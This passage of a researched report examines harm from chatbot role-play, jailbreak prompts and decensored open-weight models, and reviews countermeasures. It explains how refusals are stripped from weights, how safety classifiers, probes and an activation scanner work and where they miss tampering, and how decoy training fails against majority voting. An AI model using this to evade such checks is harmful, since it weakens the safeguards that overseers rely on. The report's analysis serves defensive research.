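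Graphika counted more than 10,000 characters that sexualised minors. Nearly all were on one platform for sharing character cards, where it found 7,140 in one category and about 4,000 in another. Some characters may have been in both categories, so the total may include duplicates. The other four platforms together had more than 100. The difference could reflect stricter moderation on those four, or less open labelling.

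The researchers counted labels and didn't talk to these characters, so the figure is evidence that the material exists. The listings that Graphika reproduced each showed between about 20,000 and 4.5 million chats, which is some evidence of use, but they were examples chosen for a report, and one person can start many chats. Some listings advertised compatibility with leading hosted models whose providers ban such material, so running the characters on those models would presumably require a jailbreak.

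For eating disorders and self-harm, Graphika's key findings describe early and enthusiastic adoption but give no count. Its analysts talked to some of these characters and got replies that encouraged disordered eating. Most of the discussion they saw was about Character.AI, so these users generally did not need a modified model.

Hateful and violent extremist characters were much rarer. Each of the five platforms had at most 50, out of tens or even hundreds of thousands of characters, so there were at most 250 in total. Graphika thinks individuals acting alone made most of them. The low count suggests that extremism accounts for very little of the demand, but it doesn't rule out serious harm, since one character could influence one dangerous person.

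### What exposed conversations show

Researchers can rarely see how people use models they run themselves. UpGuard (2025), a cybersecurity company, could do so briefly because some people had misconfigured their servers. In March 2025, about 400 servers running one popular program for open-weight models were open to the internet at any given time, and 117 of them let anyone read the text that users had sent to the model.

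Most of these servers were hardly in use. Fifty showed only a standard test question and 44 showed nothing. The three with by far the longest prompts were running elaborate erotic role-play. UpGuard checked the two busy ones once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages, or about 40 an hour.

To estimate how many stories these came from, the researchers compared the first 100 characters of each message, where the story's setup would appear. They found 108 scenarios, five of which involved children. Scenarios averaged about nine messages, but the longest had 150, so at least one conversation was the kind of sustained role-play that short safety tests miss.

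That is good evidence that people use self-hosted models for long sexual stories, and that a small share of those stories involve children. It doesn't show how common either is, because two badly configured servers aren't a representative sample and 5 out of 108 is a share of scenarios, not users. UpGuard doesn't report whether the models' refusals had been removed. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database says the services behind the leak couldn't be identified, so the researchers couldn't find out who the users were or what happened to them afterwards.

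### Harm established or alleged in court

In the clearest case of harm to a real person, a federal judge in Boston sentenced a Massachusetts man in July 2025 to nine years in prison for cyberstalking and possessing child sexual abuse material. He had pleaded guilty to harassing women for 16 years. *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes how he set up at least three chatbots under one victim's name. The chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her.

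The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) reports that the man used platforms where anyone can design a chatbot and direct how it responds. The character was a real woman and the contact details were hers, so the harm doesn't depend on a disputed theory about fiction. Most of the campaign used fake accounts and altered images, and it began long before chat models existed, so his sentence reflects far more than the chatbots. Neither report mentions a jailbreak prompt or a decensored model.

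The best-known lawsuits also concern an ordinary platform. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the two companies agreed in principle to settle claims that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or caused other psychological harm. One claim came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who took his own life. A settlement means that no court decides what part the chatbots played in the deaths.

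Several states investigated Character.AI after a lawsuit in 2024 and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November 2026, 42 attorneys general tried to stop the bankrupt company from selling its users' conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The states said the conversations included sexual exchanges and discussions of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

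On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a bidder had bought the consumer platform for more than $32 million and would keep it running. Such a sale could harm someone who confided in a character, even if every reply was harmless. A person who runs a model at home avoids that risk, unless they leave their server open like the hobbyists UpGuard found.

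Child-protection bodies have found illegal material on chatbot sites too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, announced its first such discovery in *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025). It recorded 17 reports on one site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. Its analysts later found images of confirmed victims on chatbot pages, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), and those images harm real children regardless of what the chatbot writes. The foundation's remit covers images rather than text, and it couldn't test whether the chatbots had generated any of the images.

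### Grading the evidence

It is much easier to show that harmful content exists than to show that somebody used it, and harder still to show that the use hurt anyone. For each item, the table grades the evidence of existence, use and harm, and notes whether the item depended on a jailbreak prompt or a decensored model.

| Evidence | Content exists | People used it | Harm followed | Jailbreak or decensored model needed |
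|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters sexualising minors | Yes, more than 10,000 by label | Yes, judging by chat counts | Not shown | In some cases, probably |
| Characters encouraging eating disorders or self-harm | Yes, tested by analysts | Yes, users shared conversations | Not measured | Generally not |
| Extremist characters | Yes, at most 50 per platform | Little evidence | Not shown | Unclear |
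| Exposed role-play servers | Yes | Yes, 952 messages in a day | Not shown | Open-weight models, possibly decensored |
| Illegal images on chatbot sites | Yes, 17 reports on one site | Not measured | Yes, where the images show real victims | Unclear |
| Massachusetts stalking case | Yes | Yes | Yes, established by a guilty plea | No sign of it |
| Lawsuits against Character.AI | Alleged | Yes | Alleged, then settled | No |

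The strongest evidence of harm comes from cases where nobody seems to have needed a jailbreak prompt or a decensored model, perhaps partly because ordinary platforms already allow so much. When Wei and colleagues asked characters on 16 platforms difficult questions, most of the answers were unsafe. There seems to be no published case in which a court or researcher has traced an identifiable person's injury to a shared jailbreak prompt or a decensored model used for role-play.

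### Does access cause harm?

The harm users themselves report most often is being unable to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) sorted reports from Reddit into three types. The largest, with 125 cases, was escapist role-play, in which people became so absorbed in a fictional world that they often preferred it to their own lives. Another 86 cases involved attachment to an AI companion, and 13 involved compulsively seeking information.

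*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who neglected their friends and felt sad or anxious when they tried to quit Character.AI. Some grieved for characters as if they had abandoned them. Kieserman and colleagues read posts in which users shared screenshots showing up to 19 hours of use in a day and described losing sleep and missing classes.

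These accounts are convincing evidence that some people suffer. They can't show how many, because most people who post about addiction think they have a problem. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 posts about addiction, but they deliberately included a forum devoted to it and searched others for the word. A 2025 Autonomy Institute survey, cited by the Bureau, gives a better idea of scale. In it, 17% of British people aged 18 to 24 said they had felt dependent on an AI companion, while four in five had used one. But feeling dependent at some point is much less serious than missing school.

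It's also hard to tell cause from effect. One teenager began using Character.AI every day while sinking into depression, and either may have worsened the other. Another user averaged almost seven hours a day in the hope of feeling less lonely, and ended up lonelier. The same activity could easily hurt some people and help others. A third user was grateful for the habit because it had drawn them away from more harmful addictions.

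Character.AI's age restrictions offer a possible test. Researchers could compare users just under 18, who lost access, with users just over 18, who kept it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in sleep or loneliness would probably be due to the restrictions. The main complication is that some of the younger group will have moved to other services:

effect of stopping = difference between the groups / share of the younger group that stopped

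Suppose that stopping gives a teenager 30 more minutes of sleep a night, but 40% of those who lose access carry on elsewhere and sleep no better. The younger group would gain 18 minutes on average. Dividing 18 by 0.6, the share who stopped, gives the 30-minute effect of stopping. Teenagers who had lied about their age would complicate the comparison further. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

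Even a clear result would measure the effect of role-play as a whole, not of role-play without refusals. The kind of dependence users describe arose on a platform with filters, and a refusal may end one scene without stopping someone from spending seven hours on the next. Fewer interruptions could plausibly make a story more absorbing, but they might also let people finish it and stop for the night. To find out what effect refusals have, researchers would have to compare similar people using the same characters with and without refusals.

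### Is it only fiction?

The simplest defence of unrestricted role-play is that the characters are fictional. If an adult writes a murder scene with a model at home, there is no victim, and readers of crime novels enjoy much the same thing. Some users also describe benefits. One user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues rehearsed situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, and called this an important part of their recovery. Others used characters to overcome writer's block.

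This defence works well for most of the stories that people seem to want, including the thriller. It works much less well when the fiction involves real people. The stalker's chatbots were in a sense invented characters, but real strangers contacted his victim. Similarly, a fictional character may encourage a real person with an eating disorder to skip meals.

It is harder to tell whether fiction changes what people later do. Helen Rance of Britain's National Crime Agency says that AI-generated child sexual abuse helps to normalise and escalate abuse among offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation shares this concern and extends it to chatbots that simulate abuse, which it regards as a danger rather than a harmless outlet.

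These judgements deserve weight because they come from people with long experience of offenders. But the research the foundation mentions concerns viewing images, and neither body cites a study of text role-play. Their argument also gives little reason to expect the same effect from stories about kidnapping or murder between adult characters, so someone can consistently regard sexual fiction about children as dangerous and the cellar scene as harmless.

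### Was it available anyway?

Another argument is that blocking one route does little, because people will find another. Cristina López G., who co-wrote Graphika's study, told the Bureau, "You can't legislate demand out of people's habits", and said that some users were teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards. The developer who gained 10,000 users through Reddit is good evidence for her view.

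What matters is the difference that access makes:

added harm = risk of harm with access − risk of harm without it

The difference is close to zero for someone who would have found an equivalent story elsewhere. It's probably larger for people with only a passing interest, who might give up after the first refusal. A copied prompt also makes the most difference to these people, because they wouldn't have spent months writing one.

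The argument also depends on the alternatives being equivalent. Disturbing novels have always been available, but they don't answer the reader, use their name or continue for as long as they like. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* suggests that the ability to restart and extend stories endlessly may reinforce addictive use. If other material were just as good, people would have little reason to look for jailbreak prompts.

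### What unobserved use could hide

The lack of recorded harm from decensored models is less reassuring than it looks, because almost nobody is in a position to record such harm. The provider of a hosted model can notice dangerous behaviour, as in the Florida case reported in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). When someone runs a model on a home computer, there is no provider to flag anything and no user account for a lawyer or state investigator to examine.

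Suppose 100 people are harmed through hosted services and another 100 through models run at home. If half of the hosted cases become public but only 2% of the home cases do, the public record will contain 50 hosted cases and two home cases. Anyone who relied on that record would wrongly conclude that hosted services were 25 times as harmful.

People with something to hide may also avoid services where they can be observed. The Internet Watch Foundation found that users of dark web forums were largely unwilling to generate illegal images with a major hosted tool because they feared arrest. If offenders think the same way about text, the worst role-play will be concentrated where researchers can't see it, and studies of public platforms will underestimate it.

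None of this is evidence that the hidden harm exists. A novelist who runs a decensored model at home to finish a thriller would also leave no public record, and there could be thousands of such users for every offender. UpGuard's two servers are the closest we have to a view of such use, and 103 of the 108 scenarios on them didn't involve children.

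## What can model providers, hosting sites and lawmakers do?

The provider of a hosted model can check every message and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Hosting sites and lawmakers can act after release, but they have much more power over people who distribute models or run services than over someone writing a thriller at home.

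### Checking prompts and replies

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers don't screen for fiction itself, but the results show how accurate this kind of check can be and how little it can cost to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, which reads a reply together with the conversation that led to it and keeps checking while the model writes. An earlier version of the system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, but some dangerous replies looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Reading the whole exchange should also help with fiction, where a line like "I'll be waiting when you get home" may be a threat on its own but is ordinary dialogue after forty turns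 of a thriller.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate is about half the earlier system's, but the difference could easily be luck, since the earlier rate would give only about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries.

The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run. To save money, the team put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The small one costs about a third as much, reads everything and passes roughly the most suspicious tenth to the large one. If running the large classifier on all traffic costs 1, the pair costs

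1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier can afford a lot of false alarms, because users never notice an alarm that the large one dismisses.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which is cheaper still because it reads activations that the chat model has to compute anyway:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the model's activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the team averages the score w · a + b over neighbouring tokens, which makes the probe less likely to react to a single word such as "bomb". Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −4 each. The first token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%.

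The team ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original version in earlier research. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

The 0.05% counts flagged exchanges, some of which may have been dangerous, and leaves out any dangerous ones the system missed, so it isn't an error rate. These classifiers are designed to cover only their own subject and miss everything outside it. Detectors in general need updating as the wording of jailbreak prompts changes.

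A provider could train a similar classifier for fiction, but it would probably be less accurate. Experts can agree fairly well on whether a text helps someone make a nerve agent, but they would agree less often on whether a torture scene is gratuitous, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn that disagreement.

### Ending chats and pausing accounts

A dangerous pattern may develop over many messages that are each acceptable. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, to address this, OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. The company planned to begin introducing the changes within a few weeks.

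Someone writing a thriller could also fairly be described as fixated on violence. If the system looks for intent to harm a real person, the novelist writing the cellar scene should be able to continue. If it mainly responds to the amount of violence, forty turns about a kidnapping might be enough to end the chat. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an error rate that would show which is closer to the truth.

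Even an accurate system can flag mostly harmless people when real threats are rare. The share of flags that are correct is

d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of conversations that involve a real threat, d is the share of those that the system detects, and f is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags. Suppose that one in 10,000 violent role-plays comes from someone planning an attack, and the system detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million role-plays, it would flag 90 real threats and about 10,000 writers. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05%, there would be about 500 writers, but they would still outnumber the real threats by more than five to one.

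These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a provider should have a person read a conversation before taking serious action. That review takes staff, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing material.

The most serious action a model provider can take is to tell the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge the figure, readers would need to know how many conversations reviewers considered and how many referrals concerned a real threat. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which may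 include some of this information.

Action against accounts works best on people who value their account. Someone with nothing saved in it can open another, or switch to a service that resells access. Anyone seriously worried about detection can run a model at home. The people most affected by a suspension may therefore be regular customers with years of ordinary work in their accounts.

### What false alarms cost writers

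A writer who is wrongly refused may lose only one reply, which they can often regenerate. Ending the chat is more disruptive, because the writer has to rebuild the story's context elsewhere and may get a noticeably different kidnapper. Suspending the account also locks them out of everything unrelated to the story. An error rate that is tolerable for refusals could therefore be far too high for suspensions.

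Wrongful blocks add up over a long story, as refusals do. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.38% of turns, the rate at which Anthropic's original classifier flagged traffic, and its mistakes were independent, 53% of 200-turn stories would be interrupted at least once. At the newer system's rate of 0.05%, 9.5% would be. Anthropic's weapons classifiers presumably flag far fewer thrillers than this, but a filter for violent fiction would need to be about as accurate as the newer system for most long-form writers not to notice it.

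Even restrictions that work as intended can affect writers. ChatGPT will now give users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, and won't reconstruct an attack, even if the information is available elsewhere. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a novelist writing about a real attack will get the same restricted answer as anyone else.

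The argument for such a rule is that a provider can't easily tell a novelist from someone who claims to be one. But the material is often public, and a novelist can look up the missing detail as easily as an attacker can, so the rule would probably do little to hinder either.

Providers could estimate fairly cheaply how many of their refusals to write fictional scenes are mistaken. People would check a random sample of refused scenes against the company's own rules. About 1,000 scenes would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken refusals to within roughly three percentage points. No major provider seems to publish such a figure.

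### Adult fiction behind an age check

Some people use jailbreak prompts to get lawful sexual fiction that a provider doesn't allow. The provider could remove that reason to jailbreak by allowing such fiction for adults. OpenAI came close to trying this. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults starting in December, according to *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

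OpenAI then delayed the feature twice. Explaining one delay, a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had higher-priority work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A Crítica reports that nothing had changed by September.

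Age checks were part of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week could have had access to adult mode.

OpenAI's system predicts age from signals such as how a person uses ChatGPT. A stricter threshold would treat fewer minors as adults but more adults as teenagers. OpenAI has since strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age through Persona, a verification company. No newer error rate seems to be public.

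A provider could instead require proof of age from everyone who wants erotica. This would keep out most of the 12%, although some would borrow a parent's documents. But adults would have to identify themselves to a service that also stores their sexual fiction. Some would understandably rather copy a jailbreak prompt, after the bankrupt Character.AI put its users' accounts up for sale.

Even a perfect age check wouldn't answer every objection. Adults can become emotionally attached too. According to Android Authority, OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Separating the age groups helps teenagers only if their version is safe. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that the safeguards weren't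 working as promised.

It isn't clear how much an adult mode would reduce the use of jailbreak prompts. People who only wanted an explicit love scene would no longer need a jailbreak, but those who wanted scenes that the adult mode also barred still would. People who jailbreak models for fun would presumably move on to another restriction.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can build some protection into an open-weight model by removing dangerous material from its training data. If a model wasn't trained on text about making a pathogen more infectious, removing its refusals won't reveal much about how to do this.

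Filtering dangerous material out of training data is attractive because the protection doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. But a user can supply the missing material by putting a technical document into the context or training the model further. Filtering can also remove legitimate knowledge. And it has to happen before training, so it can't protect models that already exist.

Filtering training data does very little to stop a model from writing a particular style of story. A kidnapping scene requires no rare facts, so a model can write one using what it has learned from crime novels, news reports and history books. To filter out everything that might contribute to such a scene, a developer would have to discard a large part of literature, which would probably make the model worse at writing any villain.

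### Making refusals hard to remove

Developers can also train a model so that its refusals survive further training or other changes to its weights. Researchers have already defeated some of these methods.

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that someone will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. The released model refuses dangerous requests as usual, but if its refusals are removed, it answers with fluent instructions that contain a critical error. The paper applies this method to chemical and biological hazards.

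To teach the model to behave differently in the two conditions, Russinovich simulates the removal of refusals during training. The training minimises

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 × L_KL

L_decoy is small when the simulated decensored model gives the false instructions, and L_refuse is small when the ordinary version still refuses. L_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the newly trained model on harmless requests, keeps their everyday answers similar. In a second stage, the simulated decensored model answers each request 16 times, a judge marks which answers would fail, and further training makes the failing answers more likely than the usable ones.

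A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn such a hidden condition. Russinovich trained a model to write a meaningless marker whenever it received certain prompts. With the simulation, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its replies as released and in 99.98% after its refusals were removed. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31% to 0.14% after the removal.

The main test covered eight models from five families. Russinovich removed the refusals again from each finished model and used GPT-4.1 to check the answers for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make the procedure fail in a way a layperson wouldn't understand. Seven models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. The eighth reached only 20%, against a pass mark of 40%.

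The percentages should be compared with each model's error rate without the defence. One of the seven models gave fatally flawed answers 73% of the time with the defence and 45% without it, so the defence accounts for less than half of that model's errors.

A user can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Suppose the correct temperature appears in 30% of the answers, while ten wrong temperatures appear in 7% each. Most answers are wrong, but the correct value is the most common. Russinovich tested this by taking 64 answers to each request and choosing the most frequent value for every critical detail.

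| Defended model | Single answers with a fatal flaw | Requests for which 64 answers gave a fully usable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 90% | 8.3% (2 of 24) |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 86% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 51% | 62.5% (15 of 24) |

The defence was therefore strong for one model and weak for another, although 24 requests are too few for precise comparisons. It has no effect on jailbreak prompts, because the released model behaves much as it did before. It also assumes that nobody can get an undefended copy, so it cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

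False answers also raise an ethical problem, because a procedure that fails can still be dangerous. A wrong quantity or temperature could injure the person who tries it or someone nearby. Russinovich says that safe use would require stronger control over the false answers than the paper establishes.

For writers, though, this approach has an advantage over stronger refusals. If it worked as intended, a writer could still use a decensored version of the model to write the cellar scene. If the kidnapper recited a recipe for poison gas, the recipe would probably be wrong, but that wouldn't matter to readers. The paper's checks of general ability cover knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so they don't show whether the training would make a decensored model's stories worse.

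### Detecting altered weights

Hosting sites and companies may want to know whether someone has tampered with a model before they offer or install it. They can test it with forbidden questions, but this is slow, and a producer can train a model to refuse the familiar ones. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that examines the model's activations instead.

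The scanner gives the model 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless in each pair. It finds the direction that distinguishes the two groups inside the network, then calculates how far apart they are along it:

separation = (mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

If harmful requests average 9, harmless ones average 4 and the typical spread within each group is 1, the separation is 5. Messenger treats a separation above 3.5 as a sign of intact safety training and one below 2 as a sign that the training is missing. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

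Messenger tested 14 small models: seven ordinary chat models, two base models and five with modified safety training. The scanner classified each model using thresholds set from the other 13, and it was right for ten of the 14 (71%). Calling every model intact would have been right for seven. With only 14 models, the scanner's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 45% and 88%.

One of the four errors involved an official Mistral chat model, which the scanner classed as having no safety training. The model complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test, so the result was a useful warning about its behaviour. But a hosting site using the scanner to find tampering would have wrongly flagged the model as altered.

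The results depended on what had happened to the model's safety training:

| Condition of the model | Separation between harmful and harmless requests | Can the scanner detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No effective safety training | Almost gone | Yes |
| Weight edit that weakens the separation | Reduced, along a changed direction | Yes |
| Weight edit that preserves the separation | Normal, along a changed direction | Only by comparison with a trusted copy of the original |
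| Further training that changes behaviour alone | Normal, along the original direction | No |

The one model in the last row complied with 97% of the harmful requests, yet looked normal at every layer Messenger examined. Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546, so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse.

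In an earlier test on one model, compression had little effect on the scanner, changing its scores by at most 4.4%. The result matters because most of the supply is compressed copies, but a test on one model is weak evidence.

The scanner would be most useful for models with misleading names. Producers of decensored models usually advertise what they have done, so a hosting site can find those models with a text search. A role-play website may have renamed its model, but its customers can't scan the weights because they never receive them.

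### Taking models down

Hosting sites can also delete decensored models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs describes the repackagers as the narrowest point of the supply chain because three accounts made about half of the compressed copies. Acting against those accounts would affect more of the supply than acting against three producers.

How much it would reduce availability is another matter. Suppose each compressed copy has a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts, independently of the others. The chance that their removal would eliminate every compressed copy of a model with n copies is

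0.52ⁿ

This is 52% for a model with one copy and about 0.3% for a model with nine. The models people most want tend to have more copies, so the deletions would mainly affect obscure ones. The original uploads would also survive, and anyone could compress them again.

Removing repackagers could affect future models more, since users would have to wait for someone else to convert each one. But at least a thousand other accounts publish compressed copies. When the second-largest repackager disappeared from Hugging Face, researchers could have measured how quickly others filled the gap, but nobody seems to have published such measurements.

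Removing whole accounts would also delete many ordinary models. The third-largest repackager had more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were decensored, so closing that account would remove about 70 other models for every decensored one.

Decensored models also have lawful uses, including fiction, security testing and research on harmful text. Removing refusals from a Chinese model can let it discuss politics that its developer had to censor. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as usable for either legitimate or harmful purposes. Hosting sites have even less information about how a model is used, because they have the model but usually not the application.

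A narrower policy would remove models that their makers promote for crime or for sexualising minors, and leave up those that simply refuse less. Some uploaders would respond by changing their models' descriptions, but that would still make the models harder for newcomers to find.

Local programs could also change which models their catalogues recommend. If the catalogue that offers a decensored family by default offered an ordinary model instead, programmers who had never thought about refusals would get a model that still has them. People who want a decensored model, like the thriller writer, would still find one after an extra minute or two.

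### What the law covers

As of December 2026, the main rules in the EU, the UK and the US mostly apply to businesses and to people who publish material. Very few concern private written fiction.

| Rules | Whom they reach | Is text fiction covered? | Can they reach a model run at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers who release general-purpose models, people who modify them extensively, and businesses that build or use AI systems | No general limits on what stories contain | Not purely personal use |
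| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting sites and online platforms | Only if the text is illegal | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | Some text, but text-only pornography is outside the age-check duty | No |
| UK offences on obscenity and child abuse images | Anyone | Obscene text if published; the image offences don't cover text | Yes for illegal images, generally no for private text |
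| California and New York companion-chatbot laws | Operators of companion services | They regulate the service, with no ban on dark fiction | No |

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Open-weight developers are exempt from much of the documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

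Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule won't cover almost any hobbyist who decensors a model. The Commission evidently meant it for companies that retrain models on a large scale.

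The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content. A site that knows about illegal content and fails to act can lose its protection from liability. But a model isn't illegal just because it seldom refuses, so the Act gives hosting sites little reason to delete most decensored models.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act covers many character platforms because users share characters on them. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in 2024 that it treats chatbots made by users as user-generated content. Platforms must deal with illegal material and protect children from certain harmful content, including text that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These duties could apply to the characters that Graphika's analysts tested. The duty to check ages for pornography doesn't apply to written sex scenes, because the Act excludes text-only pornography.

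The Act was not designed for private chatbots, so a service that lets one person talk to one model, with no sharing and no web search, could fall outside it. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. That change would still not cover someone running a model alone.

An older British law, the Obscene Publications Act 1959, applies more directly to written fiction. It covers published text that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. Prosecutors used it against a man who had posted a story about the kidnapping and murder of a pop group, then abandoned the case in 2009. Writing a similar scene at home and keeping it private isn't publication. The laws on indecent and prohibited images of children apply even at home, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence covering AI tools made or adapted to produce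 such images. These image laws don't cover text-only role-play.

US state laws concentrate on companion services. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's took effect in January 2026. It requires operators who know a user is a minor to send reminders at least every three hours and to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. These terms don't clearly cover a written love scene between two characters. Other states, including Washington, passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, though not all have taken effect.

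Both laws apply to small operators. The hobbyist who read his users' conversations would probably have to comply if any of those users lived in California, but he wouldn't if he were the only user.

Some states also require age checks for sexual websites. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that applies when more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no fixed collection of material to measure. It's much harder for lawmakers to restrict fiction for adults, because the US Constitution protects most of it. Obscene text is an exception, but the Court ruled in 1969 that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

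What a person does with a story can still be a crime. The Massachusetts stalker went to prison under laws that don't mention chatbots. The same charges could have applied if he had used a model on his own computer to send strangers to his victim's door, but finding the evidence would have been harder.
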